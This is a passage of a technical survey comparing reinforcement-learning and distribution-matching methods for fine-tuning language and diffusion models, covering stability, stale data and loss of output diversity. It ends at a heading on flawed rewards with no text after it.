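Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, ask whether these methods belong to one framework or two. *Reward maximisation* raises an average score, while *distribution matching* defines a target distribution and then fits the model to it. Their example of distribution matching is distributional policy gradients (DPG), which minimises forward KL using samples from the current model. Generative Distributional Control, which Korbak and colleagues cited in their Bayesian argument, uses a variant of DPG.

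Let $P(x) = p_{\text{pre}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\alpha}$ be the target before normalisation. The DPG update is

$$\frac{1}{Z}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\Big[\frac{P(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\, \nabla \log p_\theta(x)\Big].$$

This gradient has the same form as REINFORCE with $P/p_\theta$ as the reward, but DPG doesn't maximise the average reward. That average, taken over the model's samples, is $\sum_x P(x) = Z$ for any model that gives every output some probability. Korbak and colleagues point out that the reward depends on the model, so the gradient of its average has a second term, which DPG omits. Because the average is constant, the second term cancels the first.

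The resemblance still lets DPG borrow a baseline from reinforcement learning. DPG's average reward is $Z$, which stays fixed during training, so all past batches can be used to estimate it. The average penalised reward, however, changes with every update. Adding the baseline improved results on tasks that controlled the topic, sentiment and gender balance of generated text, and made training more sample-efficient.

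Korbak and colleagues place KL-penalised reinforcement learning between the two frameworks. They accept that it matches a distribution, but object that the reward and $\alpha$ define the target only implicitly. They also say reward maximisation can't express a requirement such as "half of all texts should mention women", because it scores one text at a time.

The objection holds for reward maximisation without a penalty, but not for the penalised version. Suppose the pretrained model mentions women in 20% of its texts. At $\alpha = 1$, a reward of $\ln 4$ for each of these texts multiplies their total weight by four, from 0.2 to 0.8. The other texts also have a total weight of 0.8, so half the texts in the tilted distribution mention women. The developer needs the 20% figure to choose the reward, but can estimate it from samples.

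More generally, any target $P$ can be written as a reward-tilted distribution with the reward $r(x) = \alpha \log \big(P(x)/p_{\text{pre}}(x)\big)$, as long as $P$ gives no probability to outputs that $p_{\text{pre}}$ rules out. Outputs that $P$ rules out need a reward of minus infinity. Distribution matching is therefore broader than KL-regularised reward maximisation mainly because it allows other divergences, such as forward KL, and makes developers state the target explicitly.

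### What "distribution-constrained" describes

In their 2024 tutorial, Uehara and colleagues call weighted likelihood and PCL "distribution-constrained", but not PPO. The label can't describe the target, because all three methods share the same one at any positive $\alpha$. It doesn't follow the choice of divergence either, because PCL on the model's own samples has the same average gradient as a policy gradient, yet only PCL gets the label. The tutorial's PCL algorithm also samples from the current model. It works one step at a time, and with correct soft values its average gradient at each visited state is that of the reverse KL to the optimal step distribution.

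The label does describe how people tend to use the methods, since only PPO can run without a penalty. Weighted likelihood in the tutorial also trains on steps drawn from the pretrained model, so outputs that are rare under that model seldom influence training. This keeps the fine-tuned model close to the pretrained model's common outputs while training is incomplete, but the optimum would still be far from them if $\alpha$ were small enough.

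In their 2025 tutorial, Uehara and colleagues instead sort the methods by divergence. They match weighted likelihood to forward KL and PPO to reverse KL, and describe PCL as closely related to reverse KL. They also argue that forward-KL training towards the optimal steps "inherently avoids" over-optimising a flawed reward, because its samples come from a modified version of the pretrained model and so tend to look natural. But a model that fitted $p^*$ perfectly would exploit the same flaws in the reward as a perfectly trained PPO model with the same $\alpha$, because both would sample from $p^*$. Any protection has to come from an imperfect fit, for example because the samples miss outputs whose reward is too high.

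## What makes each method stable or unstable

Researchers often describe one fine-tuning method as more stable than another without specifying what they measured. In their 2025 tutorial, Uehara and colleagues make three claims of this kind:

- Weighted maximum likelihood is stable because it is supervised learning towards a fixed target.
- PCL is more stable than minimising the reverse KL directly, because the samples in its loss need not depend on the weights being trained.
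- PPO is unstable because its data, and the probability ratios in its objective, change along with the model.

The tutorial argues for these claims but doesn't test them experimentally.

### Four meanings of stability

At least four measurable properties go by the name:

- *Gradient variance* is how much the estimated gradient differs between batches when the model stays the same.
- *Collapse* is a sudden drop in reward during a run.
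- *Sensitivity to stale data* is how much the final score changes when the samples get older and nothing else changes.
- *Drift* is how far the model has moved from the pretrained one by the time it reaches a given reward.

A method can reach similar rewards across seeds and still drift far from the pretrained model. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise an aesthetic score that could be queried only a limited number of times. One baseline, SEIKO, backpropagates a learned approximation of the reward through the sampling steps, with a KL penalty. One version of SEIKO reached an aesthetic score of 7.80 with a standard deviation of only 0.11 across three seeds, but it drifted severely, and its ImageReward score, which reflects how well images match their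 prompts, fell to −1.69. PPO with a KL penalty reached 6.63 with a standard deviation of 0.45, and its ImageReward score was also poor, at −1.35.

None of the studies discussed here compares weighted likelihood, PCL and PPO with the same model, reward, KL coefficient and sampling budget. Black and colleagues compared weighted regression with policy gradients, but they used no KL penalty and compared only the rewards achieved. The evidence for each claim therefore comes from narrower tests.

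### A fixed target, but not always fixed data

Exact soft values depend only on the reward and the pretrained model, so the best step from any partial output stays the same throughout training. Plain expected rewards also depend on the current model, so they change as it is trained. In the four-output example at $\alpha = 1$, the average reward after B rises from 1.040 with the pretrained digits to 1.848 with the optimal ones, while the soft value stays at 1.504. In *VARD*, Dai, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict the average final reward from each noisy sample, then adjust the diffusion model towards higher predictions. They note that the predictions become inaccurate once the diffusion model changes, so they keep retraining the network. Average rewards also leave out the penalties on later steps, which shifts the optimum in the same way as in *DPOK*.

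Even with a fixed target, the gradient can be noisy. Suppose the four-output model has one adjustable score per output and has already reached $p^*$. Weighted likelihood still draws outputs from the pretrained model, and each sample's gradient raises the probability of that output in proportion to its weight. These effects cancel on average, but with weights divided by $Z$, a single sample's gradient for B1's score has a standard deviation of 0.79, compared with an average gradient of 0.28 at the start of training. For PCL with the correct $\log Z$, and for a policy gradient with the matching baseline, every sample's gradient at $p^*$ is exactly zero. Weighted likelihood therefore needs large batches or a decreasing learning rate to settle. A small $\alpha$ can cause problems much earlier, because it leaves few samples with useful weight.

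The training distribution can also change while the target stays fixed. If the partial outputs are sampled from the current model, their distribution changes as the model is updated, which is one of the tutorial's criticisms of PPO.

### Three ways to estimate soft values

Soft values define the target of value-weighted likelihood, so the target changes when the estimates of those values change. Uehara and colleagues describe three ways to estimate these values, each with its own kind of error.

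**Monte Carlo regression** lets the pretrained model complete many partial outputs and fits a function $f$ to the exponentiated rewards:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(e^{r(x)/\alpha} - f(s)\big)^2\Big].$$

The best fit is the conditional average, $e^{v(s)/\alpha}$. The method has no systematic error with unlimited data and a flexible network, but its training targets can vary enormously, from 1 to about 485 million when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\alpha = 0.05$. A few high-reward completions then dominate the squared error, and the fit can be very poor everywhere else.

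Taking the logarithm afterwards adds a bias. If we estimate the soft value of B from a single completion at $\alpha = 1$, the estimate averages 1.040, which is the plain average reward. With two completions it averages 1.272, still below the true value of 1.504. Value-weighted likelihood can avoid this bias by using $f$ directly, but one-step PCL needs $v$.

**Soft Q-learning** fits each value to the estimated value of the next state, working backwards from the rewards:

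$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(e^{\hat v(s')/\alpha} - f(s)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\hat v$ is the current estimate, and $s'$ is one pretrained step after $s$. The targets vary less because $\hat v(s')$ already averages over what follows, but errors pass from one step to the next. If every regression overestimates $e^{v/\alpha}$ by 2%, the estimate is about 2.7 times the true value after 50 steps. The targets also change whenever $\hat v$ does, so a method that relies on soft Q-learning has no fixed target until the values converge.

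**One-step prediction**, which VIDD also uses, requires no training. It uses the reward of the predicted finished sample, $r(\hat x_0)$, as the value. This approximates the soft value by the average reward, and the average reward by the reward of the average output. For example, if a noisy sample could become −1 or 1 with equal probability and the reward is $x^2$, both possible outputs have a reward of 1, but the prediction is 0, which has a reward of 0. Language models have no comparable one-step prediction, so they generally need regression or soft Q-learning.

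### How better predictions can destabilise training

Kang and colleagues built their method, Soft Q-based Diffusion Finetuning (SQDF), on one-step prediction. At each denoising step, it minimises

$$-\gamma^{\,t-1}\, r\big(\hat x_0(x_{t-1})\big) + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_t) \,\|\, p_{\text{pre}}(\cdot \mid x_t)\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The prediction is least reliable at the noisy early steps, where $t$ is large, and the discount $\gamma^{t-1}$ reduces their influence.

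The discount also changes the optimum. A discount of $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, would multiply the reward at the first of 50 steps by about 0.006, which has the same effect on that step as making the KL coefficient 175 times as large. Removing the discount slowed training at first and eventually gave a higher aesthetic score, but prompt match and diversity fell substantially. The discount reduces drift partly by keeping the early steps close to the pretrained model.

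To improve the predictions, Kang and colleagues used a consistency model, a network trained to produce a finished image in one step from any noise level. They also reused earlier samples stored in a replay buffer. The table shows the effect of removing each component and includes two measures of diversity.

| | Aesthetic score | DreamSim diversity | LPIPS diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 7.87 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
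| Without the consistency model | 7.10 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Without the replay buffer | 8.06 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The consistency model sped up reward optimisation. The buffer's benefit is less clear, because without it diversity was only slightly lower and the reward was higher.

Denoising in several steps can also improve the prediction. Two steps worked much better than the standard one-step prediction, but four made training unstable, which Kang and colleagues attribute to high-variance gradients. More steps should give a more accurate value, but the gradient has to pass through all of them, so an accurate value estimate can still be a poor training signal. Methods that use only the value, such as value-weighted likelihood, don't have this problem.

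### PCL compared with direct reverse-KL training

The argument for PCL is sound when the data are fixed, because the whole-path loss is then an ordinary function of the weights. When the samples come from the current model, the gradient of this loss matches a policy gradient on average, so any advantage of PCL can only come from a difference in noise.

Direct reverse-KL training doesn't have to be noisy either. SQDF is an example. Without the discount and with exact soft values, its loss at each step is $\alpha$ times the reverse KL to the optimal step, plus a constant. It backpropagates the reward's gradient through a single denoising step, which usually gives much less variance than a policy gradient. The noisy starting points $x_t$ can come from the replay buffer, and only the step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$ must come from the current model. Kang and colleagues didn't include a path-consistency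 method among their baselines, so their results don't show whether SQDF is more stable than path consistency learning.

PCL has its own source of instability, because the log-ratios in its loss are unbounded. If the current model assigns a stored text a probability about three million times lower than the pretrained model does, the log-ratio is −15. With four responses per prompt, this one text raises the batch estimate of $\log Z$ by 3.75, and the loss pushes down the probabilities of the other three. With 20 responses, the shift is only 0.75. A learned $\log Z$ avoids this sudden shift but has errors of its own.

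Variance is a problem in practice. In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) train language models with the whole-path loss and a batch estimate of $\log Z$. They acknowledge that the gradient of this loss can have high variance because the loss works on whole texts. In some experiments they use 20 responses per prompt, while comparable methods use about four. Learning values for partial texts, which they leave for future work, could reduce the variance but would introduce the errors of soft Q-learning.

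### What clipping costs PPO

PPO has to correct for training on text sampled from an older version of the model, and an exact correction is impractical for long texts. If the current model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the old model did, the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole text is about 21,000. PPO instead uses a separate ratio for each token and clips it. This avoids such large ratios, but the correction is no longer exact.

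The clipping limit is also relative. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, while one with probability 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. At that rate, the rare token would need about 35 batches to reach 0.5. With old data, if other updates have already raised a good token's probability by more than 20%, the token contributes nothing to the update, although its probability may still be far below optimal. These effects can be small, since clipping hardly mattered in the image experiments of Choi and colleagues.

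Uehara and colleagues also say that PPO often gets stuck in suboptimal local minima. If the model is flexible enough to give every output its own adjustable score, $J$ has no suboptimal stationary points, because its gradient is zero only when all penalised rewards are equal, which happens only at $p^*$. Training can still nearly stall when the model almost never samples good outputs, and a real network may have other stationary points.

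### Evidence on stale data

Bartoldson and colleagues designed their system to train on old samples. Some GPUs continuously generate responses with slightly outdated copies of the model and add these responses to a replay buffer. Another GPU trains the model on the buffer without waiting for new responses. For a fraction $m$ of the prompts, it uses responses from its latest exchange with the other GPUs. For the rest, it selects responses from the whole buffer, either by reward or at random, so some may date from near the start of the run.

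In one experiment, a 410-million-parameter Pythia model was trained to summarise Reddit posts using data of different ages, with a larger $m$ meaning more recent data. A larger reward model preferred its summaries at a rate of 0.67 with $m = 0.4$, 0.82 with $m = 0.5$ and 0.80 with $m = 0.6$. Recent samples seem to matter a good deal, even though the loss has the same minimum for any data that cover the possible outputs. But the pattern is irregular and only three settings were compared, so the results don't give a reliable estimate of how old the data can be before the method fails.

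In the main comparison on this task, the method matched PPO's win rate of 0.86 and had almost the same perplexity (1.13 against 1.14), a rough measure of drift. Its clearest benefit was speed. On similar hardware, it trained almost 50 times as fast on grade-school mathematics as VinePPO, the only baseline with comparable accuracy. Much of this speedup probably comes from generating and training at the same time, which the off-policy loss makes possible.

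Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, tested staleness more systematically. They compared GRPO, a PPO-style method, with AGRO, which minimises the variance of the penalised rewards within each group of responses. AGRO's loss is therefore the whole-path PCL loss with a batch estimate of $\log Z$, up to a constant factor. Their own method, GGPO, replaces the variance with

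$$\alpha \log\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m e^{R_i/\alpha}\Big) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m R_i,$$

where $R_1, \dots, R_m$ are the penalised rewards of $m$ responses to one prompt. This is zero when they are all equal. It is also $\alpha$ times the forward-KL loss in Fawkes and Hartford's family, with the value of $\log Z$ that fits the group best.

The methods differ in stability mainly because of how much one response can influence the update. Suppose a group contains each of the four example outputs once, before fine-tuning. In the GGPO update, the multiplier for B1 is 0.42 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.75 at $\alpha = 0.25$, and it cannot exceed 0.75 in a group of four. With the squared loss, the multiplier rises from 0.35 to 1.39 over the same change in $\alpha$ and has no upper limit. A lower learning rate can offset the overall growth as $\alpha$ falls, but not the effect of a single response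 with an extreme log-ratio.

The experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems for 8,000 updates, with eight responses per prompt. The model that generated the responses stayed fixed for $N$ updates at a time, so the oldest responses were $N - 1$ updates out of date. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks, in per cent, over three training seeds.

| | $N = 8$ | $N = 128$ |
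|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.6 | 39.0 |
| GRPO with truncated importance weights | not tested | 40.7 |
| AGRO | 45.1 | about 40.9 |
| GGPO | 46.6 | 46.4 |

In single runs, GRPO's accuracy barely changed up to $N = 64$ and dropped only at 128, so this PPO-style method tolerated moderately old data well. The squared loss started from a higher accuracy but lost slightly more overall. GGPO was almost unaffected. These results don't fit a simple claim that PPO is fragile or that path-consistency losses are immune to stale data.

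The comparison is complicated by the reference models, because GRPO kept the initial model as its reference while AGRO and GGPO replaced theirs with the current model every 160 updates. If each of the resulting 50 stages had reached its optimum, the accumulated tilt would correspond to $\alpha = 0.0002$ instead of the nominal 0.01. With a fixed reference and $N = 8$, GRPO scored 42.6%, AGRO 41.5% and GGPO 33.0%, though the AGRO and GGPO scores come from single runs.

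GGPO's low score must come from the run stopping far from its optimum, not from the fixed target. At $\alpha = 0.01$, that target multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{100}$, so the optimal model would almost always solve any training problem that the initial model can sometimes solve. GGPO's robustness to stale data was shown with a moving reference, and Zhang and Zhang don't report a staleness test for AGRO or GGPO with a fixed one.

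In another experiment, the models trained for 400 updates on one stored set of responses, with no fresh data. GGPO raised accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 33.0% to a peak of 59.8% after 240 updates. AGRO and GRPO with truncated importance weights peaked at the same point. By update 160, exact importance weights for GGPO would have had an effective sample size below 0.1%. GGPO doesn't use these weights, so it could keep learning for a while, but the model had moved far from the data and accuracy eventually fell.

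### KL direction when the target is known

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied the direction of the KL and the source of the data independently in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate an 8-billion-parameter teacher on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions, using texts from either the student or the teacher. At every token, they computed the forward or reverse KL over the whole vocabulary, so they didn't have to estimate it from sampled tokens. They ran each combination with two learning rates and three seeds.

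Across both data sources and both learning rates, average accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% with forward KL but ranged from 35% to 72% with reverse KL. On the medical questions, at the lower learning rate, raising the teacher's sampling temperature from 0.5 to 1 increased the accuracy of reverse KL on teacher texts from 5.7% to 27.0%, while that of forward KL moved only from 68.2% to 68.0%. Removing the usual limit on gradient size hurt reverse KL much more than forward KL.

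Drift, by contrast, depended mostly on the learning rate and only modestly on the data source. Average performance on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate but fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one. Researchers who compare methods at different learning rates could therefore easily mistake an effect of the learning rate for one of the loss.

The gradients help to explain the difference in sensitivity. For forward KL, the derivative with respect to a token's logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which always lies between −1 and 1. Piskorz and colleagues prove that when the source of the texts changes from $\rho$ to $\rho'$, the expected update changes by at most

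$$2\sqrt{2}\, L\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\rho, \rho')\big],$$

where $L$ limits how strongly the weights affect the logits and TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of texts for a prompt. Shifting 1% of the probability to other texts changes the expected update by no more than $0.028L$.

They also prove that no such bound holds for reverse KL in general. Suppose there are two possible tokens. The student gives each a probability of one half, and the teacher gives the first a probability of $\delta$. The reverse-KL derivative for the first token's logit is $\tfrac14 \ln\big((1-\delta)/\delta\big)$, which is 1.15 when $\delta$ is 0.01, 3.45 when $\delta$ is one in a million, and grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches zero. The forward-KL derivative never exceeds 0.5 here. A small change in the texts can therefore change the reverse-KL update a great deal if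 the new texts contain a token that is likely under the student but very unlikely under the teacher.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee but, as Piskorz and colleagues state, it doesn't show that reverse-KL training is always unstable. If the log-ratios between student and teacher at each position span a range of at most $R$, reverse KL satisfies a similar bound with $2LR$ in place of $2\sqrt{2}L$. In an experiment on longer mathematics solutions, reverse KL on the student's own texts gave the highest accuracy at the lower learning rate, although each setting was run only once.

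Before fine-tuning towards $p^*$, the log-ratio between the model's step and the optimal step depends on the next state only through $v(s')/\alpha$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so do soft values, so $R$ in the conditional bound is at most $1/\alpha$. This limit is 2 at $\alpha = 0.5$ but 100 at $\alpha = 0.01$, so the guarantee for reverse KL is much weaker when the penalty is small.

However, the stronger guarantee for forward KL doesn't carry over to weighted maximum likelihood, which has to estimate the target from samples. The distillation program has the teacher's probability for every token. With weighted likelihood, the average gradient is still bounded, but the gradient from a single batch can be very large if the batch contains a rare output with a high weight, and is missing that output's contribution otherwise.

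## What reaching the optimum does not secure

Even if the model samples exactly from $p^*$, its outputs can be much less varied than the pretrained model's, and they can also be worse if the reward contains errors.

### How much variety the target keeps

Under $p^*$, the odds between two outputs are their pretrained odds multiplied by $e^{d/\alpha}$, where $d$ is the difference in their rewards. When $d = 0$ this factor is 1, so two outputs with equal rewards keep their pretrained odds at every $\alpha$. If two correct proofs earn the same reward and one was a hundred times rarer than the other before fine-tuning, it is still a hundred times rarer at the optimum. When $\alpha$ is small, a small difference in reward can outweigh the pretrained odds. At $\alpha = 0.001$, which *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* describes as a common setting, a difference of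 0.1 multiplies the odds by $e^{100}$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$.

If the rarer output has the higher reward, $\alpha$ determines which output is more likely under $p^*$. They are equally likely when the reward gap equals $\alpha$ times the gap in pretrained log-probability. In one of the paper's examples, the common output has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, and the rarer one has 1.0 and −5.95. The rarer output is therefore more likely only when $\alpha$ is below $0.25/1.9 \approx 0.13$.

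GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the usual settings specify a concentrated target, so even a perfect optimiser would lose variety. By their demanding standard, a distribution is multimodal only if every high-reward output has a high probability. With a pass/fail reward, correct answers keep the same relative proportions under $p^*$ as under the pretrained model, so $p^*$ doesn't narrow their range. The term "mode collapse" therefore describes the target much better when rewards differ than when they are equal.

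The paper extends its conclusion to the reversed penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{pre}} \,\|\, p_\theta)$. Outputs with equal rewards still keep their pretrained odds, but differences in reward shift the odds much less. For example, if two outputs are equally likely before fine-tuning and have rewards of 1 and 0.9, then at $\alpha = 0.001$ the lower-scoring one has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-44}$ under the usual penalty and 0.5% under the reversed one. Both targets concentrate on the higher-scoring output, but in practice the other output is only ever sampled under the reversed penalty.

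This helps explain why Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They argue that the usual penalty speeds up the loss of variety, and replace it with forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. On mathematics and database queries, this improved both the accuracy of single attempts and the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Their penalty uses samples from the initial model, so it can restore answers that the current model no longer produces. The usual penalty can't do this because it is estimated from the current model's samples.

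### Small majorities and lost viewpoints

A small reward gap often reflects disagreement between people. If 55% of annotators prefer one answer and 45% the other, their Bradley–Terry scores differ by $\ln(55/45) \approx 0.2$. If the pretrained model gives both answers equally often, $p^*$ reproduces the 55–45 split at $\alpha = 1$ but gives the majority's answer 98% of the time at $\alpha = 0.05$.

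In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained language models to favour one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism over collectivism. The favoured side soon dominated the models' answers, even on topics left out of training. The models also became worse at choosing the opposite side when explicitly told to, and this decline was larger with a weaker KL penalty. They usually no longer recognised which answer matched the requested view, and training on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost ability.

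The formula for $p^*$ doesn't predict this second loss, because it applies to each prompt separately and the training prompts contained no request for a viewpoint. The damage spread because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. To address the dominance itself, Dierking and colleagues propose maximising the usual objective subject to a prescribed mix of viewpoints. The new optimum differs from $p^*$ in the proportions of the viewpoints, but keeps the relative probabilities of outputs within each viewpoint.

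### Rescaling the rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the rewards so that $p^*$ itself is spread out. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for good outputs and picks the good output $z$ in the batch to which the pretrained model gives the highest probability. Every other good output $y$ then gets the reward

$$r(z) + \alpha \big(\log p_{\text{pre}}(z) - \log p_{\text{pre}}(y)\big).$$

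The added term exactly offsets the difference in pretrained probability, so all good outputs are equally likely under the new target. The change to the reward can be small. If one correct answer is nine times as likely as another under the pretrained model and $\alpha = 0.1$, the rarer one's reward rises from 1 to 1.22.

A perfect fit to this target could be undesirable for long texts. The pretrained model has no influence above the threshold, so an awkward solution that passes is as likely as a fluent one. Long passing texts also far outnumber short ones, so together they would take most of the probability. In practice, training reaches only texts that the current model samples, which limits the problem.

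In the simplest experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had to output either 1 or 2 in the right format, and both answers earned the same reward. With ordinary training, all but one run ended up giving only one answer. With MARA, many runs gave the two answers about equally often. Most, but not all, of the collapsed runs settled on 1, the more likely answer before training. A run that settles on the less likely answer can't have reached $p^*$, because $p^*$ preserves the original odds, so the target can't be the only cause of the collapse.

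The next experiment trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on open-ended chat requests and scored the results with a reward model not used in training. RLOO is a policy gradient method that uses the average reward of the other samples as its baseline.

| | Held-out reward | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
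| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, reversed penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for reward and 0.25 for distinct answers, so the evidence for more variety is modest. Semantic diversity didn't improve. The gain in held-out reward is clearer, at least with the reversed penalty.

In drug design, MARA raised the number of different high-scoring molecules found with a fixed number of reward evaluations. The count rose from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task at a score threshold of 0.80, and from 1,098 to 1,235 on another at the stricter threshold of 0.85. But the molecules weren't more different from each other. On the first task, the number of structurally distinct groups fell from 67 to 59.

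### Collapse on the way to the optimum

Training can lose variety that the target would keep. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, locate the cause in expected reward itself. Suppose the model has one adjustable score per output, and training follows the exact gradient of expected reward without a penalty. The score of output $i$ then rises at the rate $p_i a_i$, where $a_i$ is its advantage, so

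$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and a wrong answer has the remaining 0.5. Both correct answers have the same advantage, but the more common one's score rises 1.5 times as fast. Solving the equations shows that the ratio of their probabilities grows from 1.5 to 4.8 when the error rate has fallen to 1%, and to 38 at 0.01%. The growth never stops, but it slows as the errors disappear, because the advantages shrink towards zero.

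Sinha and colleagues say that their equation holds regardless of the KL regularisation, provided the objective remains expected reward. But a KL penalty changes the objective, so the advantages in the equation must be computed from the penalised reward. At $p^*$, these advantages are all zero.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the standard argument for the penalty as a safeguard. If the pretrained model gives every output some probability, the penalised objective has a unique maximiser that also does so. The paper infers that the model can't collapse onto a few outputs. The mathematics is correct, but the inference is too strong, because a positive probability can be as small as $4 \times 10^{-44}$, so the model can still put nearly all its probability on a few outputs.

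When $\alpha$ is small, the penalty also pulls the odds only weakly back towards their pretrained value. If the odds between two equally rewarded answers drift to ten times their pretrained value, their penalised rewards differ by $\alpha \ln 10$. At $\alpha = 0.001$ this is 0.0023, which batch noise can easily hide. That would explain the runs that settled on the wrong one of two numbers.

Sampling noise can keep reducing the variety of a model's outputs even after the model solves every training problem. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a network of 100 nodes. Without a KL penalty, its paths kept becoming less varied after it had reached 100% accuracy on the training problems. This is probably because each batch reinforces only the paths it happens to contain,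 so a path that becomes rare by chance is seldom sampled and reinforced again. The KL penalty preserved variety but reduced accuracy somewhat.

Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the current probability of its outcome. Without a KL penalty, the resulting updates stop when probabilities are proportional to the original rewards. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with an entropy bonus, while the modified version covered all four.

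In practice, the method estimates an outcome's probability from how often it appears in the group of samples, which requires a sensible definition of "outcome". If eight long solutions are all worded differently and each counts as its own outcome, the correction multiplies all eight rewards by eight and leaves their relative sizes unchanged.

### A penalty on correct answers only

Several methods from 2026 change the penalty instead of the reward. For a pass/fail reward, *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the reversed KL into three parts. Let $c_{\text{pre}}$ and $c_\theta$ be the two models' probabilities of a correct answer, and let the superscripts $+$ and $-$ mark their distributions over correct and incorrect answers. Then

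$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{pre}} \,\|\, p_\theta) = \mathrm{KL}(c_{\text{pre}} \,\|\, c_\theta) + c_{\text{pre}}\, \mathrm{KL}(p^+_{\text{pre}} \,\|\, p^+_\theta) + (1 - c_{\text{pre}})\, \mathrm{KL}(p^-_{\text{pre}} \,\|\, p^-_\theta).$$

The first term keeps the model's accuracy close to its pretrained level, and the last keeps its distribution over wrong answers close to the pretrained one. The CoKL method penalises only $\mathrm{KL}(p^+_{\text{pre}} \,\|\, p^+_\theta)$, which measures the change in proportions among correct answers. For any coefficient, its optimum gives only correct answers, in their pretrained proportions. This is the distribution that $p^*$ approaches as $\alpha$ falls to zero.

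The paper proves that an ordinary KL penalty always leaves some errors at the optimum, but the error rate depends heavily on $\alpha$. If the pretrained model is right 25% of the time, $p^*$ is wrong 52% of the time at $\alpha = 1$ but only 0.014% at $\alpha = 0.1$. CoKL's greater advantage is probably that it separates two effects of $\alpha$, so a developer can firmly preserve the relative proportions of correct answers without limiting accuracy.

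CoKL compares the model with a stored set of correct answers sampled from the pretrained model, so it can't preserve what the pretrained model never got right in those samples. Unlike MARA, it also doesn't make rare correct answers more common relative to other correct answers.

### Scoring the whole distribution

An ordinary reward scores each image separately, so ten near-copies of a good image earn ten high scores. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, add a penalty $\mathcal{R}(p)$ that depends on the model's whole output distribution. Its derivative supplies an extra reward $r_{\mathcal{R}}$ for each image, so that the effective reward is

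$$r_{\text{eff}}(x; p) = r(x) + \lambda\, r_{\mathcal{R}}(x; p),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. If $\mathcal{R}$ measures lack of diversity, for example, an image earns less the more it resembles the others generated for the same prompt. The optimum is still the pretrained distribution tilted by the exponential of a reward, but that reward now depends on the optimum itself. There is no explicit formula, so the method evaluates the extra reward at the current model and updates it as training proceeds.

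Passaro and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and compared their method with a baseline that had a tuned KL-style penalty. At the same reward, their method produced up to 29% more diversity and up to 12% less drift from the pretrained model. One version penalises maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that can be estimated from samples without an image-recognition network. It reached a GenEval score of 0.95 with 9% more diversity and 7% more training time than the baseline. This result is better evidence than those from the versions that reward diversity directly, because those versions should score well on diversity anyway.

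### Moving samples instead of reweighting them

KL regularisation can only make existing outputs more or less common. Mammadov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WTF?!*, replace it with a transport cost, which measures how hard the model's path from noise to image has to be steered away from its original course. Each starting noise $x$ then goes to the endpoint $y$ that maximises

$$\lambda\, r(y) - c(x, y),$$

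where $c(x, y)$ is the cost of steering to $y$ and $\lambda$ plays the role of $1/\alpha$.

Suppose a pretrained model produces two clusters of images equally often, and one cluster scores 1 higher than the other. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the KL-regularised optimum produces an image from the lower-scoring cluster about once in 22,000 samples. If a transport cost replaces the KL penalty, images in that cluster move towards better ones nearby. They cross to the other cluster only if the extra reward exceeds the transport cost, so both clusters can survive.

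This is useful when the clusters are different styles, but less so when one cluster contains failures, because the failures may survive too. The method also needs a reward with a usable gradient and outputs that can change continuously, so it doesn't apply directly to text. On ImageNet and text-to-image generation, Mammadov and colleagues report higher reward than the baselines, with similar or greater diversity and up to 280 times less training compute. Much of the saving comes from starting with a network that can turn noise into a finished image in a few steps.

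### When the reward is wrong

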